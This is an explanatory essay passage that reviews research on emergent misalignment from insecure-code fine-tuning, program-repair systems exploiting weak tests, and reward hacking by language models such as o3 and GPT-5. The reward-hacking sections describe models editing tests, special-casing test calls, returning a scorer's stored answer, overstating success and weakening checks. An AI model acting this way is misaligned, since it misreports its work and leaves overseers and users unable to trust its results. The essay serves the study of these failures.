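- **Jailbreak training.** Models that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't become misaligned in the same broad way. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests, so a general loss of refusals doesn't explain the effect.
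- **An educational reason.** The answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it openly and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the content of the code is not enough.

Betley and colleagues suggest that what matters is the perceived intent behind the answers.

### What the educational control tests

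The educational control keeps the code the same and changes only the stated reason for it, much like the test that paired one sorting specification with three different comments. If the model had learned only how to write this code, the stated reason should not have affected its later answers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason could matter. Suppose the answers could come from a competent, a careless or a malicious assistant, which respond to an innocent request with insecure code 2%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. Suppose also that all three are equally likely to write insecure code when users ask for it.

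| Type of assistant | Before any examples | After one insecure answer | After three | After three that users asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 33% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Careless | 9% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 17% | 75% | 1% |

A single insecure answer points mainly to carelessness, but repeated ones point to malice, because even a careless assistant gets most answers right. Insecure answers that users requested provide no evidence about the assistant's character. Training doesn't literally carry out this inference, but it could push a model that has learned what different kinds of people write toward the same conclusions.

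The control comes close to testing perceived intent, but it differs from the sorting test. The control concerns the intent of the assistant who gives the answers, not of the user whose request a model would have to read charitably. The researchers also measured the effect on conversation, not on whether new code did what a user wanted.

Changing the reason also changes whether the answer fits the request. Without the educational reason, users ask for working code and get something worse, so the model might learn to give worse answers than requested without inferring why. A further control could separate these two explanations by using answers that fall short without suggesting bad intent, such as code that is correct but very slow.

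### Other explanations for the effect

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens earlier safety training, so harmful behaviour that was already in the model comes back. He compared three versions of a Qwen model: one that was only pretrained, one that its developer had also trained to follow instructions, and a copy of the second that researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code versions gave similar, relatively high probabilities to an answer that began with a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-trained version gave it a much lower probability.

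This may explain some of the harmful answers, but it can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Qwen that had only been pretrained, so it had little safety training to lose. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The model answered everything with code, so they had to put each question inside a web application for it to complete. They warn that insecure code is sometimes hard to distinguish from a misaligned answer.

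Erosion also doesn't explain why the same code would wear away safety training in one case but not the other. Giordani himself found that the stated reason changes what the model learns. He calculated how each example would change the model's internal numbers, and the changes from plain and educational examples were often unrelated or opposed, even though the answers were identical. The opposition may be partly an effect of his method, because he subtracted the mean before comparing the changes. If this was the mean over both datasets, any consistent difference between them would look like opposition. The difference might also partly reflect how the requests were worded, rather than only the purpose they state.

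Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the model also becomes worse at keeping different characters distinct. They had models answer a 30-question moral questionnaire, with ratings from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose an extreme rating 19% of the time originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The same character's answers to a repeated question also became less consistent after training on insecure code, though much of this loss occurred with secure code too.

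This would explain blunter and more erratic characters, but it is less clear why they would be malicious. Costa and Vicente suggest that the collapse may happen alongside a shift towards a darker character, not instead of it. Their main comparison was with secure code, so it doesn't show whether an educational reason prevents the collapse.

A third proposal explains the educational control better. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on answers it represents as false can make it broadly misaligned, even if the answers are harmless. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with slightly wrong solutions to over 60% with the most absurd ones. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but still tended to prefer the right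 ones in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

On this account, GPT-4o became misaligned because it was learning to present code as good help when it had information that the code was bad. There is no such conflict when the user asks for insecure code for an educational reason, because insecure code is then the right answer.

But we would expect much the same results if the model were inferring the author's character. An absurd solution is less likely than a slightly wrong one to be an honest mistake, so it is stronger evidence that the author is dishonest. Measurements of the model's internal state also shifted towards dishonesty as the answers got worse.

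In another experiment, the researchers taught a model false facts about recent events in two ways. One used training examples from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other used examples from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. This fits both the inconsistency explanation, because the story left the trained model with less belief in the true fact, and the character explanation, because someone who believes a falsehood isn't lying. A better test would use answers that the model represents as false but that an honest person would plausibly give, such as an out-of-date fact with a date attached.

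### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

The evidence from the educational control has also become less clear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the same educational data and confirmed that GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they put each question inside a request that resembled the training examples, mentioning a class and stating that the purpose was legitimate, GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The change hardly affected GPT-4o, whose rate was only 0.3%.

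Other interventions hid the effect more thoroughly. When only 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told it to write its answers as a Python string.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training to make the bad behaviour seem expected. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant", it could still give misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest. The two instructions are almost opposites, so the model was probably responding partly to the form of the instruction and not only to its meaning.

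These results weaken the evidence from the educational control but don't overturn it. If a legitimate reason fully explained the insecure code, as in the invented numbers above, the model should have learned nothing harmful for a cue to bring out. GPT-4.1 evidently did learn something harmful from the educational examples, perhaps because a user who insists that a request is legitimate sounds suspicious.

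But 7.1% is still far below the roughly 50% that Betley and colleagues report for GPT-4.1 after training on plain insecure code, although the two figures come from different prompts. For GPT-4o, the model in the original comparison, the educational reason removed nearly all of the effect, with or without a cue. The stated reason therefore matters a great deal, but it is uncertain how much of its effect depends on purpose and how much on wording.

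### What the models had learned before the code

The main limit on all this evidence, as with Marks and colleagues' account, is that the models were trained on a great deal of prose before the insecure code. Even the version of Qwen specialised for code could write in English about what it would do as ruler of the world.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue lists of numbers under an instruction to be evil, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on the lists with the instruction removed. That copy also became misaligned, mostly when questions were formatted like the training data. The lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. A network trained only on numbers could learn that these were common, but it would need prose to learn that people find them sinister.

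Codex had also started from a general language model. This made training faster, but Chen and colleagues were surprised that it didn't improve final performance. They suggest this was because the code dataset was so large. A model trained only on code might therefore write code about as well as Codex, but they didn't report the buggy-prompt test on such a model.

A code-only model couldn't answer Betley and colleagues' questions, but a researcher could look for a similar effect in its code by fine-tuning one copy on insecure functions and another on the same functions with a comment such as "vulnerable on purpose, for the security course". If only the first copy began to write other kinds of harmful code, such as functions that delete users' files, the stated purpose would have affected what the model learned. Sun and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that this would happen, since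 flaws of one kind hardly spread to others in the agents they tested. However, those agents had only read the insecure code and had not been trained on it.

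## What solvers do with gaps when they have no human examples

If knowledge learned from people's work keeps a solver from returning an empty list, solvers without it should exploit gaps more often. Automatic program repair is a good field for checking this, because researchers can give different solvers the same faulty program and the same tests. The solver looks for a patch, a change to the program, that makes every test pass. Researchers call such a patch plausible, and call it correct only if it also repairs the fault. If a patch is plausible but incorrect, the tests have a gap.

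### How GenProg searches

GenProg, the system that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. It makes many randomly changed copies of the program and counts how many tests each one passes. In the next round, it makes more new versions from the copies that passed more tests, changing them further. The search succeeds when a copy passes every test.

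This count of passed tests often gives the search little guidance. For one fault in the interpreter for the PHP language, the faulty version passes 6,956 of 6,957 tests. A copy with a nearly correct change can get the same score, and so can a copy with a pointless one. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, point out that in such cases GenProg's search can become little better than random. A rival system that searches at random reportedly finds patches faster than GenProg.

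GenProg relies on some human work, since people wrote the program it changes and a user chooses which file it works on. But it has no examples of repairs, and its score doesn't depend on whether a repair looks sensible.

### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which describes the sorting case, also describes similar ones. In one experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring procedure then gave every program perfect marks. In another project, researchers limited processor time to stop programs from running forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

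A solver could fill some gaps by knowing about the subject, without knowing anything about the researchers. An evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that scored twice as well as the best designs from another method, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another algorithm, searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, put all the atoms at the same point in space. Knowledge of lenses and atoms would be enough to avoid both results. A system trained on existing lens designs would probably never propose a lens that thick, because no design in its data has one.

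These cases can't show how often solvers exploit gaps, because nobody submitted the runs that went as planned. The organisers also chose only 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and they describe the collection as "greatest hits". Some tasks have no gaps to exploit. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the rules of chess left no gaps for it.

### What GenProg's patches did

GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 faults in a set of large open-source programs. Qi and colleagues examined all 414 patches behind that claim and found that only 110 gave the right output on the original tests. GenProg had accepted the other 304 because of errors in the scripts that ran the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error and did not check the image it produced.

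Five of the 414 patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 faults. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, either removing code or returning early from a function. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made all the tests pass. Some of these patches removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that would let an attacker run code remotely. Others left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

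To find out how much GenProg's search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete code. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 faults and correct patches for three. GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two.

Deleting code is sometimes what people want. Both of GenProg's successes were deletions. In one case, Python's developers had deliberately removed support for dates with two-digit years, and the benchmark had mistakenly counted this as fixing a fault. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the benchmark's 105 "faults" were deliberate changes like this, which leaves 69 real ones.

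They also checked whether stronger tests would make GenProg find correct patches. They repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed every wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. GenProg found no correct patches in these reruns, although *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that closing loopholes eventually led to properly repaired programs.

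One reason may be that GenProg could hardly ever have produced a correct patch. A later system called SPR can generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and GenProg could have generated only three of those patches. A solver that can't produce the right answer can only exploit a gap or return nothing, however much it knows about people. GenProg's record shows that ordinary tests are easy to exploit, but it doesn't show that GenProg exploited them because it lacked human examples.

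### SPR and Prophet

*Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* (2016) removes this difficulty by comparing two of Long and Rinard's systems, SPR and Prophet. Both choose from the same candidate patches, use the same method to find suspicious statements and run the same tests. They differ only in the order they test the candidates in.

SPR follows rules its designers wrote, such as trying changes to existing conditions before other changes. Prophet learned the order in which to try changes from 777 repairs that programmers made in eight open-source projects. When the researchers ran Prophet on a program from one of those projects, they excluded that project's repairs from its training.

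They also tested the candidates in random order and in order of how suspicious the changed statement was. The table gives the results for the 69 real faults. The candidates include a correct patch for only 19 of the faults, so 19 is the highest possible score.

| Order of testing | Faults with a correct patch found within 12 hours | Faults where the first plausible patch was correct |
|---|---|---|
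| Random | 14 | 7 |
| Most suspicious statement first | 15 | 8 |
| SPR's hand-written rules | 16 | 11 |
| Prophet's learned ranking | 18 | 15 |

The last column is the fairest measure of charitable reading because it shows how often the first plausible patch is the repair the developers meant. Prophet succeeded about twice as often as random order. Its lead over SPR is less certain, because it did better on four faults and worse on none, which would happen one time in 16 if each difference were equally likely to favour either system.

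GenProg repaired only one of the 69 faults, but human examples explain only part of the difference between one and 15. Trying candidates in random order repaired seven, so better candidates account for much of the difference. Those candidates also reflect some human knowledge, since people chose the kinds of change to include, such as putting a condition around a statement.

The strength of the tests also matters. For five of the 19 faults, every plausible patch was correct, so the order made no difference. On the other 14, the first plausible patch was correct 10 times with Prophet, six times with SPR and three times with the suspicion order. Ten of Prophet's 15 successes were in the PHP interpreter, which has far more tests than the other programs.

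*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined larger sets of candidate patches and found that plausible patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds or even a thousand to one, though only by tens to one for PHP. Adding more kinds of change made correct patches available for more faults, but SPR and Prophet often found fewer of them, because testing took longer and the systems were more likely to reach a wrong plausible patch first. Information about what the programmer meant therefore matters more when the search is wider.

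Prophet found a plausible patch for 39 of the 69 faults, but for 24 of these the first one was wrong. In at least 20 of those 24 cases, the candidates included no correct patch. A system with an accurate model of what the developers wanted might have returned nothing, but Prophet accepts any patch that passes the tests.

Long and Rinard judged the patches themselves, as people who build repair systems often do. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes a common alternative, in which researchers check patches with independently generated tests. The risk of bias in Long and Rinard's judgments seems small, because every patch they counted as correct had the same effect as the repair made by the software's own developers.

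### What Prophet learned from people's repairs

The PHP fault with 6,957 tests shows what Prophet's ranking does. A PHP program can check whether a string has a character at position 1000. If the string is too short, the answer should be no, but the faulty interpreter could also report an error. The correct patch puts a condition around the line that reports the error. One wrong candidate instead makes the function return before it stores its result. The test that exposes the fault doesn't check that result, so the wrong patch passes too.

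Prophet ranked the correct patch higher and returned it. Its ranking heavily penalises patches that exit a function just before a statement that stores a value. SPR found no plausible patch for this fault within the 12 hours allowed.

Prophet gives each candidate a score proportional to

(1 − β)^r · exp(θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …).

Here *r* is the changed statement's position in the list of suspicious statements. The number β is between 0 and 1, so statements further down the list score lower. Each φ is 1 if the patch has a particular feature and 0 otherwise, and each θ is a weight that Prophet learned from the 777 repairs. If leaving a function early had a weight of −2 (an invented number), it would multiply a patch's score by about 0.14.

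These features record things like whether the patch puts a condition around a call to another function, and whether that condition checks one of the current function's inputs. None of them describes a person. Long and Rinard deliberately excluded variable names, because names tie a patch to a particular program. This also removed some of the best evidence of what the programmer had in mind.

Prophet's success is therefore better evidence that human data is useful than that a system needs to model authors. Prophet learned what correct repairs tend to look like and applied the same weights to every program, much as the frequency explanation describes. It has a human model in the broad sense, because its weights help predict which repairs people will accept, but they contain nothing about the skill, beliefs or purpose of whoever wrote the program.

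The two-digit dates show the drawback of this. Prophet's candidates included the deletion that Python's developers wanted, but Prophet ranked it low because programmers' repairs rarely consist only of deleting code. Information about the developers' purpose, such as a note announcing the change, might have corrected the ranking. Long and Rinard didn't test a version of Prophet with that kind of information, so their experiment can't show how much an author model would add.

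Learned rankings don't always beat simpler methods. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) compared a newer learned ranking with several simple rules. The learned ranking won every comparison on a benchmark of faults in Java programs, but on two other benchmarks it lost to a rule that picks the most common candidate patch.

### Wrong patches by language models

Language models have learned from far more human code than Prophet's 777 repairs, and from a great deal of prose. If learning from human data makes solvers less likely to exploit the literal specification, a smaller share of the language models' plausible patches should be wrong.

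Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. A system receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs some of the developers' tests, which the system hasn't seen.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied the plausible patches of three systems built on language models. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' own, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected a sample of 77 that differed and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong. For GenProg,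 105 of 110 plausible patches (95%) were wrong.

Some of the language models' mistakes resemble GenProg's. SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. One system's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check instead. But 27.3% of the differences in the sample arose because a patch changed more of the program's behaviour than the developers' patch did, which is unlike GenProg's tendency to delete features.

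Most errors language models make in program repair are of other kinds. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), the most common error was misidentifying the cause of the fault. Plausible but wrong patches accounted for 16.38% of the errors, including a patch by Claude with a narrow rule fitted to the failing test. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of several repair methods, which concluded that fitting patches too closely to tests may be less of a problem than researchers had assumed.

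We would expect the fall from 95% to 11% if human data helps, but human data isn't the only difference. GenProg had only the tests to go on, while the newer systems also read a description of the problem, which leaves fewer gaps. Hiding the tests matters too, because GenProg kept changing programs until something passed, and a system that never sees the tests can't do that. When its patch is plausible but wrong, the system has usually made a mistake that the tests missed. The two sets of problems also differ, and some of the developers' repairs may have been in the language models' training data.

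People may also reject a patch that does what the tests check. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of projects in the benchmark review patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had originally accepted. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' plausible patches.

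Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others were rejected only because they were badly written. The models also had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

Tests can also fail correct patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In an archive of Java repairs, Nafis looked at model patches identical to the developers' own, which should have passed. The archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's identical patches as failures, but only 2.5% of another model's. Errors like these could create or hide a modest difference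 between two solvers. They can't explain GenProg's record, because Qi and colleagues found or wrote a test that exposed each wrong patch.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, came closer to GenProg's situation by letting language models revise their patches to pass tests. Newly reported problems rarely come with tests, so many repair systems have a language model write some from the description. Among patches that passed such tests at the first attempt, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the developers' hidden tests.

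The researchers then had each model revise the patch or the test, up to 15 times, on problems where its first patch had failed the generated tests. Each model got 22 more patches to pass, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's were still wrong, about 61% of the 44.

In one of these problems, a web framework displayed stored data in the wrong format. The revised patch handled the example in the generated test, but when it couldn't convert the data to the right format, it showed the marker for an empty value instead of the data.

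Trying to pass a test probably contributed to this higher error rate, but the first attempt had failed on these problems, so they may have been harder than average. Some of the generated tests may also have been wrong. Hiding the test and telling the model only whether its patch had passed didn't reliably reduce the share of wrong patches.

When the models could revise their patches against the developers' own tests, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's were wrong. The error rate was bound to be lower, because these patches had already passed the tests that exposed most of the earlier mistakes. The remaining wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else.

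## Whether knowing what was meant prevents literal exploitation

Ignorance is enough to explain why GenProg emptied lists, because GenProg contained no information about what sorting is for. Language models have trained on a great deal of code by people who wanted their lists sorted. If learning what those people intended were enough to make the models follow the intent of a task, they would rarely exploit gaps between its wording and its intent, and further training with rewards wouldn't make them exploit those gaps much more often.

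### Before and after reinforcement learning

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to measure the effects of reward training. In each, a model can score well by doing something its developers or users wouldn't want. In one setting, the model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model is told in the prompt that an automatic check will look only for a correctly formatted answer to every task, so it can pass by making up the missing answer. In another, the model sorts a user's email and can hide a message recommending a different email assistant.

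Two settings use programming problems with a deliberately wrong unit test, whose expected output contradicts the problem's description. The model gets three attempts, sees each test's expected output, and can enter a command to give up. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a program that passes every test counts as an exploit.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models, from DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. The second model in each pair came from the first through further training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The second model exploited more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings, to about four times its earlier level, and by 43% in the others. The OLMo pair had the smallest rise, but its first model had already trained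 on answers written by two reasoning models.

On one reading, this shows that knowing what people intended isn't enough to prevent exploitation. The models had already learned from a large amount of human writing before reinforcement learning began, and that training seems unlikely to have erased what they knew about what people want from code. But they exploited the tests more after reinforcement learning than before it.

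The lower rates beforehand could also be an effect of pretraining. Programmers seldom write a function with a special exception for one faulty test, so a model that has learned to write code as they do should seldom write one either. But the earlier models had almost certainly also been trained to follow instructions, since one of the settings has them serve customers in conversation. That training may account for some or all of the difference. A fairer test of pretraining would include models with no post-training.

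The earlier models may also have been less able to exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that these models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file. Suppose a model adds an exception for the wrong test in 20% of the problems it can otherwise solve. If training raises the share it can solve from 40% to 80%, its exploit rate across all problems doubles from 8% to 16%, even though it is no more inclined to exploit than before.

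Ability probably isn't the whole explanation. If a model could already do more than a quarter of the tasks, greater ability alone could not produce a fourfold rise. In two of the non-coding settings, the model only has to pick the multiple-choice option that the prompt describes as high-scoring, which takes hardly any ability.

The researchers couldn't determine whether models exploit tests because training rewarded similar exploits or because of the general reasoning style it gives them. They also tested several leading commercial models. Letting these models reason longer raised their exploit rates slightly overall, though every model had at least one setting where the rate fell.

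### Models that can state the intention they violate

Reinforcement learning might have made the models worse at recognising what users want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides evidence against this for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. (Reward hacking is another name for literal exploitation, used mostly for systems trained with rewards.) One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scoring program timed it and compared its result with a known correct answer. o3's program searched for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off a step the scorer needed to time it accurately.

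METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the same information was active while o3 was writing the program, since the question may suggest that something is wrong. But a comment in the program calls the copied answer a "shortcut path". METR also reviewed a small sample of o3's private reasoning, supplied by OpenAI, and found that it discussed the exploits much as the output did.

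METR also tried telling o3 more plainly what it wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned an exploit in 16 of 20 runs. It did so in 19 runs when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, in 16 when told "Please do not cheat", and in 14 when told "Please do not reward hack". It also did so in 14 when the prompt explained that researchers would use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease, though METR warns that this story was contrived enough for o3 to notice. Twenty runs per prompt are too few to rank the prompts, but a lack of instruction evidently wasn't why o3 exploited the task.

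These cases were among the worst. On HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks, reviewers found exploits in only 0.7% of o3's runs, though they may have missed some. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, exploits were over 43 times as common. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, but the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

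People who attempted the same tasks earned more for higher scores, and METR knows of only one who used an exploit like o3's. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Even so, the comparison suggests that understanding a scoring rule and wanting a high score don't always lead to exploitation.

### Tests that contradict the request

In METR's tasks, somebody has to judge whether an unusual solution is clever or illegitimate. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by making the tasks impossible. They took short problems from LiveCodeBench and larger ones from SWE-bench, then had a language model change the tests to contradict the written description. If the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, a changed test might require it to report that 7 isn't prime. For each task, they either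 altered one expected result or kept the original test and added one that demanded a different result for the same input.

The instructions gave the description priority over the tests and forbade changing the tests, so any solution that passed had to be an exploit. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Some solutions changed the tests. Others counted a test's calls to the function so that they could return a different answer the second time.

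Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions and the options that models had. The table gives exploit rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording instead of loose | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict wording instead of loose | o3, LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict wording instead of loose | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
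| Strict wording instead of loose | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Adding an option to call for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Adding an option to call for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

An ordinary function can't return two different outputs for the same input. To pass contradictory tests, a model has to deliberately write something odd, so it must have registered the contradiction in some form. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% also shows that it could recognise a bad test and leave it alone. The change of wording seems to have affected how GPT-5 responded to the contradiction more than its ability to find it.

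GPT-5 and o3 exploited over 85% of the problems even under a wording that did not ask for code that passes all the tests. The loosest wording did ask for this, which could reasonably be read as permission to exploit the problems.

The strict wording told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. In the SWE-bench runs, however, the software kept returning failed tests and asking for another submission, so a model that correctly decided to stop could not. Once the researchers provided a phrase that ended the task and called for a person, GPT-5 and o3 used it often, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that giving models a way out strongly reduced exploitation in those from OpenAI and xAI but did not reduce it in the others.

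This may be why the extra instructions did so little in METR's experiment, since they ruled out an exploit without giving o3 an alternative if it couldn't meet the target honestly. It also suggests that the models may not have had all the knowledge they needed. A programmer who finds a wrong test will usually tell whoever wrote it, because she assumes they would want to know. GPT-5 could tell that the test was wrong, but it may not have inferred that the user would rather hear about the error than see the test pass.

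### Measurements on newer models

These experiments used models from 2025. Rogero collects results from 2026, which suggest that better models still exploit tests. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted an exploit in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model evaluated with the same set-up. In July, OpenAI models broke into the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

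Other results are harder to interpret. The programming-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but someone who only wanted the bug fixed might be pleased. In another benchmark, the models' reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of exploits, and the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Some exploits may therefore come from a mistaken idea of what the user would accept.

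There is also no clear trend with ability. Cursor found that more capable models generally exploit more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same general trend, but their exception was Claude models. On a benchmark called SpecBench, more capable models exploited less. If knowing people's intentions prevented exploitation, the models that understand people best should exploit least, and only the SpecBench result fits that.

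Most of these figures come from tests that make exploitation easy, so they are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged that the evidence on reward hacking supported only a rating of "weakly plausible", because rates were low and the behaviour hadn't been confirmed under natural conditions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and covers systems available up to mid-2025. Since then, the research group Transluce has examined transcripts of real coding sessions. Rogero reports that nearly 2% contained severe cases of models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

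### Erdős problem 124

Literal exploitation is also possible in formal proofs. Lean rejects any wrong step, but it checks the proof against a formal statement, which can differ from what a mathematician meant.

In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of a problem by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns sums of distinct powers. In base 3, these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on, the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. Choose several different bases d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

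1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of one such number from each base?

The answer depends on whether the powers include d⁰, which is 1. If they do, the proof is short and begins by listing the powers of all the bases in order. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list starts 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.

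1. Suppose the powers listed so far add up to S and can make every number from 0 to S. If the next power, x, is at most S + 1, adding it to the list makes every number from 0 to S + x possible.
2. For each base d, the powers below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series.
3. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because of the condition on the bases. So S is at least x − 1, and x is never too large for step 1.

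Every whole number is therefore a sum of the required kind. The first step is a known result called Brown's criterion.

In *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996), Burr, Erdős and colleagues had asked a harder version of the question, where the sums can't use 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 then can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the argument fails at the start. This version also has to exclude bases that all share a common factor, because even bases, for example, give only even sums. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements in Lean, now lists the versions with and without 1 separately.

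Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. The missing hypothesis apparently rules out using 1. Nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the problem. Aristotle found and formalised the solution within hours.

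Mathematicians discussed the result on a forum for Lean users, in a thread preserved as the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. About three hours into the discussion, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, replied that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős really had posed, in two obscure collections in 1997. He compared its difficulty to a competition problem's and noted that the solution appeared not to cover the harder version.

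Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly, but he called this "pure speculation". He also noted, as a reason for doubt, that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it, in which case Erdős could have meant exactly what he wrote. The case is therefore a less certain example of a gap than the order-only sorting test. It isn't a clear example of literal exploitation either, since nobody knows whether Erdős would have rejected the answer.

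### Where charity can enter a proof

Even a prover that had worked out what Erdős probably meant would have had to prove the statement it was given, because Lean would have accepted only a proof of that statement. When a proof checker is used, reading the problem charitably can affect the result only when someone writes the formal statement or questions it.

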